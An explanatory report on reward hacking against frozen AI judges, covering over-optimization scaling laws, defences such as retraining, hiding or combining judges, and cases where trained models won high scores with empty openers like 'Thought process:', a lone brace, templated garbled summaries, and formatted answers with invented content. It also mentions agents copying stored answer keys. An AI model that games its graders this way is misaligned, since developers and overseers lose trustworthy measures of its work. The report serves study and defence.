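# Training against fixed AI judges: what models learn to exploit in text, code and images, and whether changing or hiding the judge prevents it

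## How a model is trained against an AI judge

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it to produce outputs that people want, such as correct answers, working code or helpful replies, and they use reinforcement learning for much of this training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a second AI model, called the judge, and the model being trained is called the policy. A judge is frozen if its weights and instructions do not change while the policy trains against it. Developers also use this setup to train models that generate images.

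The judge's score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a careful reader would think an essay good, so researchers call it the proxy reward. To find out whether training has worked, an experimenter also needs a gold standard, which can be human ratings, an exact checker, or a stronger model whose scores the experiment treats as true quality. The proxy reward and the gold standard usually rise together at first. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold standard falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes reward hacking to compression. A judge reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities to one number, so very different outputs can get the same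 score, and a fabricated argument may score as high as a valid proof.

### The loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The policy receives a prompt, for example a maths problem or a request for advice.
2. It produces several outputs for that prompt. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the outputs and returns a score for each output.
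4. An algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the better-scoring outputs become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts with new prompts and a slightly different policy.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) sampled eight outputs per prompt and ran training for up to 1,000 updates. Their policy had 1.7 billion parameters and their main judge had 32 billion. That judge wrote out its reasoning before each score, but the update used only the score, and the policy could not see the reasoning. An outsider can also fool a judge by computing inputs designed to mislead it, but such attacks belong to the neighbouring field of adversarial robustness. A policy in training finds a judge's flaws using only the scores.

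### Reward models and prompted judges

One of the two main kinds of judge is the reward model, a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number as a score. Its developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit the model to those choices. In the usual method, the more one response outscores the other, the higher the predicted probability that a person would choose it. Fitting raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices people actually made. Only the difference between scores affects this probability, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

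The other kind is an ordinary language model with written instructions to grade. It can reason in words before it gives a score, and developers can change what it rewards by editing the instructions. It may grade one output at a time or compare two or more side by side. Aggarwal and colleagues showed their judge each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. The judge may also receive a reference answer to grade against. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, a reference answer raised one judge's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.8 points across 11 judges when a stronger model supplied the reference. Both figures come from fixed test sets, not training runs. Usage varies, but this report uses "judge" for both reward models and prompted graders, as *Examining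 Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does with "LLM-judge".

Developers have less need for an AI judge when answers can be checked exactly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released language models, describes training that used both exact checks and a judge. For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, the trainers ran test cases. For instructions with countable constraints, small functions checked each one. But about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 training prompts were general chat, and no exact check can decide whether a reply to a personal question is good. People could grade such replies, but not as fast as a training run produces them. The trainers used a fixed copy of another model, Qwen3 32B, to give each reply a score between 0 and 1, with a reference answer when they had one.

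Exact checkers also have limits, even in mathematics, because two correct formulas can look quite different. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on problems whose answers included equations and matrices. With a rule-based checker, the model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 16.3, while with a strong language model as the judge it rose to 31.8. With a much smaller judge, which had agreed with human labels in 83 per cent of cases on a test set, the score fell to 9.5. So a judge with passable accuracy on a test set can still make a model worse when used in training.

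### GRPO, KL divergence and best-of-n

The update in step 4 is often GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, keeps an extra model in memory to estimate how well the policy should do on each prompt. GRPO replaces that model's estimate with a baseline computed from the group's scores, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. If eight answers average 0.5, an answer that scores 0.8 has an "advantage" of +0.3 and becomes more likely, while an answer that scores 0.4 becomes less likely. The original version also divides by the spread of scores within the group. *Olmo 3* leaves out that step because dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly vary.

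This arithmetic affects reward hacking in two ways. First, a judge that adds 0.2 to every score changes nothing, because the addition cancels out, but one that adds 0.2 only to answers with a certain opening line pushes the policy towards that line whenever some answers in a group have it and others lack it. The policy must therefore already produce a flawed pattern now and then before reward can strengthen it. Second, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO assigns the same value to every token, or word fragment, of an output, so padding in a high-scoring answer is reinforced as much as the reasoning that earned the score.

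KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Each output of the trained policy has a ratio, which is how many times more likely the output is now than it was under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, measured in nats. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. At 4 nats, a typical output has become about 55 times more likely, since e⁴ ≈ 55. Many training recipes reduce the reward in proportion to this divergence. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of output that the judge was trained on.

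Developers differ on whether to keep the penalty. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a small one. *Olmo 3* drops it, calls that common practice, and reports that the removal "does not lead to over-optimization". One result in the same report is slightly at odds with that claim. When the developers extended the run of their largest model from 750 to 2,300 steps, scores for maths, reasoning and instruction-following rose, but the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that relies on a model judge, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Chat was the domain with the frozen judge. The fall may have another cause, such as the weight of the other domains in the training mix, and nobody repeated the long run with a penalty for comparison.

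Best-of-n optimizes against a judge without any training. The experimenter samples n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Researchers like it because it is simple and because they can estimate the divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, with the natural logarithm. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be smaller.

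### Why a frozen judge is a fixed target

A reward model is trained on outputs from earlier models that people have labelled, so its scores are reliable, at most, for similar outputs. A prompted judge may have had no such labels, but its developers will also have tested it on some existing set of texts. Training is then meant to make the policy produce something different. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) formally describes how, in the classical setup, the reward model and the policy start from the same distribution of outputs, but the policy's distribution shifts with every training step while the reward model does not adapt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises engineers to watch for outputs with unusually high reward and little independent support.

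Drift alone would only make the judge's scores noisier, but selection steers the policy toward answers the judge overrates. Suppose the judge scores one new kind of answer too low and another too high. The policy soon stops producing the first kind, so that error no longer appears, and it produces more and more of the second. A frozen judge will make the same overestimate at step 1,000 that it made at step 10.

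There is some evidence that a judge gives a more useful reward when it has been trained on answers from the policy it will judge. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three versions of one judge by the same recipe, varying only which model's answers each was trained on. A policy averaged 43.4 per cent on five mathematics competitions when its judge had been trained on that policy's own starting outputs. The averages were 41.1 and 40.4 per cent with judges trained on other models' answers, and 41.9 per cent with the same judge given no extra training. The gap is only suggestive, because the matched judge came out ahead on three of the competitions and slightly behind on the other two. The experiment also measured only how useful the reward was, and did not test whether the policy exploited it.

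A frozen judge can also remain reliable as the policy's outputs drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose score is meant to be the probability that an answer is right, and compares that score with an answer key on all 25,600 of the policy's outputs from each run. The typical gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and although answers grew longer, the extra length did not increase the reward. The runs were fairly short and used questions with definite answers, which is about the easiest setting for a judge, but they show that a policy does not always move quickly beyond what a fixed judge can score accurately.

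### The over-optimization curve

Researchers had seen over-optimization before, for instance with frozen reward models in games, but measuring it properly would have meant paying people to rate outputs at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each frozen proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to measure the quality of the outputs. They never used the gold scores to train the policy.

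The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, flattened and fell. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but they fitted the gold score with one short formula for each method of optimization. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

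The constant a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

As an invented example, let a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, so that R = d − 0.25d². The slope is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about n = 148. Sampling more than that and keeping the output the judge scores highest lowers the gold reward. At d = 4 the gold reward is back to zero, and that output is no better than one picked at random. Reaching this point would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, which is one reason why best-of-n in everyday use seldom shows the full collapse.

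For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, as the paper notes. The two formulas also can't be used to compare the methods directly at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

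Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. As the proxy judge grew, b shrank smoothly, so the gold score began to decline later. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

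The shape of the curve also helps identify the cause. If a judge's score were true quality plus random noise of the same size, both following the bell curve, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of real improvement, however far the selection went. Such noise can slow improvement but not reverse it, so it cannot explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the judge will keep rewarding length well after answers have become too long for readers.

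The set-up has two weaknesses. The gold standard was a reward model of the same family as the proxies, so both may miss flaws that a person would notice. The researchers also thought the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, so they cautioned against extrapolating the curves to more capable systems.

### What the 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labelled comparisons, but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives a law for the height of the peak in terms of M, the number of preference comparisons used to train the judge, rather than the KL divergence. The highest achievable gold reward grows as a + b√(log M), with new constants a and b.

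M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random draws lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect reading of the data cannot yield a gain much above that. A separate argument limits the gain based on K, the divergence allowed for the policy. Together, the two limits imply that the gain grows as √min(log M, K). The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further gains nothing more from the comparisons and increases the risk of over-optimization.

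To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and raised the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each judge they located the peak of the gold reward under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest judge, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and the researchers could distinguish the two logarithmic forms statistically only with the two larger judges and noise-free labels. Returns diminish severely under either form. For example, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6.

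The experiment added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest judge data set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. A limit more directly relevant to frozen judges in training is that Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. They used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of the same samples, and both methods choose among outputs the starting model had already produced. The √(log M) law remains untested under reinforcement learning, which can make outputs common that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

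## Five views on how to keep a judge from being exploited

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization, but researchers still disagree about how to prevent it. Most of their proposals fit a simple model from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a judge's score is the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. The bias covers whatever the judge rewards for the wrong reasons, such as length, flattery or an answer's claims about its own correctness. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps raising the average bias.

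Developers could try to remove a judge's bias before training, correct it as it appears, dilute it by using several judges, keep the policy from finding it, or base the verdict on something an answer's wording cannot change. They can combine these options, and some researchers argue for more than one.

### Build a better fixed judge

On this view, a judge has a limited number of flaws, and developers can repair them before training starts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a reference and reply yes or no. Many accepted answers that consisted only of a colon or an empty opener such as "Thought process:". To fix this, the researchers cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. These new examples excluded the tricks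 used in testing. The resulting judge still resisted those tricks almost perfectly, which suggests that it had learned something general about empty answers. The researchers leave other patterns, such as displays of self-checking at the end of an answer, to future work.

Many judges grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces reward hacking to missing or incomplete criteria, which can let a poor answer earn full marks. It looks for these loopholes while a language model is generating the rubric, before any policy trains on it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* argues for spending more computation on the judge, since a judge that reasons at length may catch flaws nobody listed in advance. It also calls for more robust judges, because policies trained against its reasoning judges learned to deceive stronger judges as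 well.

A fixed judge also gives a stable reward. *RRC* (2026) makes this argument about a judge that compares each output with several other answers and rewards it for each one it beats. If those answers come from a frozen model, the reward for a given output does not depend on the policy's current weights, and training changes only how often the policy produces each output. If the answers depend on the policy's current weights, an output that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn a low one later. This breaks an assumption behind the training algorithm and makes its updates noisier.

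Freezing the judge also makes it easier for experimenters to interpret a rise in reward. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained chemistry models to describe molecules. A frozen copy of the same model served as judge, and the reward was the probability it gave to the original molecule after reading the description. If the judge had changed too, a rising reward could have meant either better descriptions or a more lenient judge. The same ambiguity would have made it unclear which actions to credit during training. Kong and colleagues therefore call the frozen judge a "strict control variable". The same reasoning applies to Gao and colleagues' curves, since only the policy changed during their runs. Still, Kong and colleagues consider it promising to let judge and policy develop together, and one version of their method replaces the judge with the improved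 model between rounds.

The stability argument applies most strongly to a judge that changes at every step. Under GRPO, occasionally updating the judge between steps leaves the comparisons within each group intact. Keeping the judge fixed also does not remove any bias it has.

If this view is right, a patch should also protect against related tricks it wasn't designed to cover, and each round of patching should find fewer flaws than the last. A judge that passes hard adversarial tests should stay reliable through a long training run. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, doubts that developers can make a judge this reliable by rewriting its instructions, because a model may underweight or ignore any rule in them. Wahi had more success with a format that required the judge to write its reasons before its score, so it could not pick a score first and justify it afterwards.

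### Retrain the judge as the policy changes

Supporters of retraining blame exploitation on drift in the policy's outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, describe three ways in which drift can make a good judge unreliable. The policy may learn to get high scores without showing the intended behaviour. It may start writing kinds of answers the criteria do not cover. Its answers may also all end up with similar scores, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

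Li and colleagues argue that adding criteria to a judge may not be enough. If a policy starts to invent statistics, a judge with a new criterion about evidence may still give the answer a high overall score, while a separate penalty for invented figures would lower it. Their system can therefore also change how the judge scores and how it combines scores.

Every five training steps, an AI agent examines recent outputs and their scores and may propose revisions to the reward. The system then scores the same outputs under the current and revised rewards, and adopts a revision only if it corrects the failure and leaves sound scores unchanged. The reward stays fixed between updates, which addresses much of the stability objection.

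Wang and colleagues also see value in updating the judge, and describe an adversarial version in which it trains on outputs that exploit it. But they warn that a judge and a policy that adapt only to each other may develop the same blind spots, and they consider human preference data a necessary outside check.

If this view is right, exploitation should grow the longer the judge goes without an update and shrink after each update. The newest outputs should also train the judge better than an equal number of old ones.

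### Use several judges, or vary what they reward

If judges make different mistakes, a trick that works on one should fail on another. If three judges each accept 30 per cent of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the same wrong answer less than 3 per cent of the time. But running several judges takes a lot of compute, so some researchers vary what a single judge rewards.

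Yang, Guo and colleagues argue in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that a fixed criterion gives the policy a stable target. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion every time, whatever else the answer contains. Their method randomly removes some of each rubric's criteria at every step, usually about 30 or 50 per cent. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that GRPO compares scores that measure the same things.

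Removing criteria at random adds noise to each answer's advantage but leaves its average unchanged, apart from a scaling factor that GRPO cancels. The noise is largest for an answer that owes its advantage to a single criterion, and small for one that is better in most respects. Yang and colleagues call this explanation an intuition, not an established mechanism. Their caution is justified, because a trick that raises the reward on average still does so under this method, only less consistently.

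Duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria express one requirement and the method removes each with 50 per cent probability, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also propose removing similar criteria as a block, which raises that figure to 50 per cent.

Others vary the judge's instructions. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, "so a policy cannot fit one fixed prompt". The judge may therefore score two answers in the same group with different prompts, unless one call scores the whole group, which the library also allows. Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend their judge mainly for evaluation, not for the training loop.

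If this view is right, over-optimization should start later or do less damage with several judges, or with one that varies. The other judges should also disagree with each other about outputs that exploit one judge.

### Hide the judge

Developers can hide a judge by withholding its grading materials from the policy. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge reads a source document and a rubric, while the policy reads only the question. This prevents the policy from simply copying the criteria into its answer. The paper treats its judge's reliability as an open question because it has no independent measurements of how well the judge agrees with people or other judges.

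Another way to protect a judge is to keep its scores out of the reward. Training then doesn't optimise the policy for that judge's preferences, so researchers can use its verdicts to detect when the training judge is wrong. For this reason, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its strongest judge only for evaluation. *PersonalPlan* (2026) also keeps all three of its evaluation models out of the reward.

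Wahi applies the same principle to a system that improves an AI agent's prompt without changing the model's weights. The component that drafts changes never receives the held-out test cases, and the system uses only their overall pass rate. Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The precaution came after agents found and copied stored answer keys.

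A held-out judge can reveal over-optimization but cannot stop it, and it will miss the exploitation of any flaw it shares with the training judge. It also becomes less independent with use. A developer who trains twenty policies and keeps the one the held-out judge scores highest is running best-of-n against that judge.

If this view is right, a policy will exploit a judge less when it cannot read the judge's criteria, and a held-out judge will still track true quality after the training judge no longer does.

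### Tie the verdict to something the wording cannot change

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that stronger judges and larger panels do not fix the main fault. A judge that reads a finished solution without a reference answer can assess only how plausible the solution looks. Training makes the policy's wrong answers more plausible, so they fool every such judge more easily.

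Adding judges may achieve little if they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of all wrong answers look weak and half look convincing, and each of two judges accepts 10 per cent of the weak ones and 90 per cent of the convincing ones. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 50 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same wrong answer 25 per cent of the time. But because both favour convincing answers, they both accept 1 per cent of the weak ones and 81 per cent of the convincing ones, or 41 per cent overall. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, the overall figure rises to 81 per cent.

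Zhou proves a similar result for any rule for combining verdicts in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that making an answer more plausible never makes a judge less likely to accept it, so it does not cover a judge that is less likely to accept polished answers.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's, and accept only if the two match. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If it solves 90 per cent of the problems that the policy gets wrong, it can accept at most 10 per cent of those wrong answers, however well the policy writes them. An ordinary judge has no such limit, so if only 20 per cent of a policy's answers are right, it could accept every answer and overstate the policy's accuracy by 80 percentage points.

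Zhou states that the remedy requires a judge that can solve the task, mistakes by the judge that are largely independent of the policy's, and a final answer that can be compared exactly. Essays and personal advice do not meet the last condition, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

An exact check can also keep wording from deciding the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict what an agent will observe after it acts. The policy had learned to praise its own output, so the developers tied part of the reward to a rule-based check of correctness, a "stable anchor". Lyngkhoi and colleagues cap the judge's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved. A policy could pass that check by copying a few words from the documents, so not every mechanical rule prevents wording from affecting the reward.

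Wahi would have a rejection by any such mechanical check always override an AI judge's approval. But Wahi also considers AI judges the only scalable way to assess meaning, and lists failures that no known mechanical check can detect.

If this view is right, a judge that commits to its own answer should keep a low false-positive rate throughout training. Panels of judges that only read the policy's answers should fail together. Committing to an answer should protect the judge less as tasks approach the limit of what it can solve.

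### Where the views part

A flaw matters in training only if the policy finds it. A flawed pattern's exposure is the rate at which it earns reward at the start of training, which equals how often the policy produces the pattern times the judge's false-positive rate on it. If a policy writes an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those answers, the pattern earns reward six times in 10,000 attempts. A fixed judge could therefore be safe despite many flaws, provided that policies rarely come across them unaided. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty-opener flaw because a policy had already found it and the training run had collapsed.

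The case for patching also depends on flaws running out, or at least becoming rare enough to ignore. Wang and colleagues warn that defences built around known exploits may work well against those but miss new ones. If the policy learns to exploit another flaw after each repair, developers will have to keep updating the judge or change what it bases its verdict on.

Whether a panel of judges is worth using depends on how far the judges share the same flaws. Researchers can measure this by comparing how often several judges accept the same wrong answer with how often they would if their mistakes were independent. The measurement has to include outputs from late in training, because judges that disagree about ordinary mistakes may still all accept mistakes that training has made convincing.

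If the policy can find a flaw in the judge from the differences between scores within a group, hiding the rubric will at most slow exploitation. In that case, only a judge whose scores aren't used in the reward will stay independent.

Retraining a judge requires correct labels for new outputs. People can provide them, but the old judge is faster, though it will approve the outputs that exploit it. Exact checks are reliable, but where they exist, developers could use them directly as the reward. Zhao and colleagues cut solutions short so that they could label them "wrong" without a grader, but this works only for flaws that developers already know how to introduce.

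## Text: what trained models write for the judge, and which flaw they find first

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed over-optimization with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a reward model in place of the raters. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of summaries. To test how far they could optimize against an early version of that reward model, they trained a series of policies with KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. A little optimization made the summaries better. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

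The paper prints samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. The summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 nats per token, which means the policy typically gave each token over a hundred times the probability that the starting model did. The samples follow one template. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" something despite a reasonable compromise, and three question marks follow. The writer says this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, swears, and begs for help ("pls halp"). The policy used this template for posts about a man who wanted to take up gymnastics and a tenant with a broken fridge. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

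When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of the team's later reward models preferred the correct version 97 per cent of the time. But it was also biased towards length. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time and the reward model only 63 per cent. The over-optimized summaries were long, which fits this bias, but nobody traced the rest of the template to a particular flaw.

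### Empty openers under a large judge

The garbled summaries were still somewhat related to the posts, but in the collapsed training run that led Zhao and colleagues to study empty answers, the policy stopped answering altogether. The policy had 7 billion parameters. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had 72 billion and was given both the question and the reference answer. The policy was trained for one pass over 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and a small KL penalty.

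Partway through training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply despite the penalty. The trained policy then answered 94 per cent of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and another 3 per cent with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The remaining replies were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90 per cent of all these replies as correct.

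To find out how common the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten empty answers on five sets of questions. Some were punctuation marks or a blank space, and the others were openers such as "Solution" in several languages. The table shows the results and how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one set of questions.

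| Judge | Agreement with people | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agree with people almost equally well, but one accepts empty answers more than four times as often as the other. A judge's average acceptance rate can also obscure a high rate for one particular string. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, rejected most of the strings but accepted "Thought process:" on 87 per cent of the problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. On school arithmetic, changing "Solution" to "The solution" cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 40 per cent to 8 per cent. All of these judges date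 from 2025 or earlier.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges' false-positive rates were low at 7 and 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and compare the reference answer with its own solution, more or less ignoring the response it should be grading. Removing the question from the prompt should prevent this, and on school arithmetic it cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 88 per cent to zero. On open-domain reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62 to 50 per cent. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the rate from 51 to 5 per cent on one mixed-subject test but raised it from 88 to 96 per cent on arithmetic. All these results come from fixed test sets.

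### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran into the same problem while trying to improve how mathematics answers are checked. Programs that compare answers by rule almost never accept a wrong one, but those in the study rejected about 14 per cent of correct ones, for example when a model wrote 45° and the answer key had π/4. The researchers therefore built a two-stage checker, in which a language model judged only the answers that a rule-based program had rejected.

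This worked with a small general-purpose reasoning model as the second stage. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained by GRPO averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples of good verification. On a fixed test set, it accepted 62 per cent of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49 per cent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

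The better judge gave worse results when used for training. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while the share of correct answers, measured with GPT-4o as the gold standard, fell steeply. Benchmark accuracy collapsed, and even the best checkpoint before that reached only 55.6. The policy had learned to submit either a single character such as "{" or a long string of random symbols.

The judge's written reasoning shows how a lone "{" could pass. On a problem whose answer was 0.3, the judge interpreted the brace as a set containing 0.3, a value it took from the reference answer in its prompt. It then reasoned that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, and accepted the response.

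The failure recurred on two other training sets. On a second collection of mathematics problems, the reward and the gold standard diverged at step 400. On a set of general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy finished at 35.9 per cent on a graduate-level science test, slightly below the 36.4 per cent it had scored before training. The reward and the gold standard did not diverge in the run that used the original, less accurate judge on the first training set.

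Huang and colleagues then tested both judges directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8 per cent of the answers and the original accepted 12.3 per cent, a modest gap given how much the outcomes differed. The original judge even accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the original judge's flaws.

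The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question and the original judge's did not, so some of the difference may come from the prompt and not the fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can greatly raise false-positive rates. Including it can't be enough on its own to cause the exploitation, though, because General-Verifier's prompt also included the question and the policy did not exploit that judge in these runs.

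One judge, xVerify, held up well both on the fixed test and in training. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4 per cent of the fake answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold standard at every checkpoint they list up to step 550. xVerify gives its verdict without first reasoning in words, and Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives a fake answer more chances to influence the verdict.

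### Headers and bullets

In the patterns so far, the model replaces the answer with something empty, which a person would notice after reading a few outputs. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which the model kept answering but changed how it presented its answers. Su was training four models with four mixtures of reward, 16 runs in all, for a project on when models should decline to answer. One run trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o comparing each reply with a reference answer. At around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5 to about 95 per cent. The other 15 runs looked normal.

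Su checked 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of the run. GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of them correct, but only 6.7 per cent of the 150 contained the reference answer. Su calls this sample cleaner than the training curve, but doesn't explain why GPT-4o's score is so far below the curve's. The 31.3 per cent is still about six times the starting model's score, even though the starting model's responses contained the reference answer slightly more often. Five repeat gradings gave nearly the same score, so the judge was making a consistent mistake.

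The policy had come to use headers, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:", often with invented content. On the type of question used in training, 59 per cent of its responses had headers, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run. To test whether the layout raised scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat the responses from several runs without changing the answers, and then graded them again. Reformatting raised the starting model's score on SimpleQA from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent.

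Su also argues that the exploiting policy gained nothing from reformatting because it had already found the style the judge liked best, but the results are mixed. The policy's SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting and fell by about 1 point when a different model did it. On the type of question used in training, its score fell by 4 or 5 points in both versions. Layout clearly swayed this judge, but it's less clear that the policy had found the best possible layout.

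Nobody has reproduced the case. Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of examples and special rules, with a five-line prompt that asks whether two answers mean the same thing. In many later runs, with different models and data, Su saw no more reward hacking. The shorter prompt may have fixed the flaw. But the hacking had occurred in only one of 16 runs under the old prompt, and Su doesn't report repeating that run with the old judge, so it may have been a rare event.

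### Predicting which flaw comes first

Each of these judges had several flaws, and the researchers learned which one the model would exploit only after a run had gone wrong. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict this beforehand. They calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying its propensity (how often the policy produces it) by the judge's false-positive rate, and expected the policy to exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

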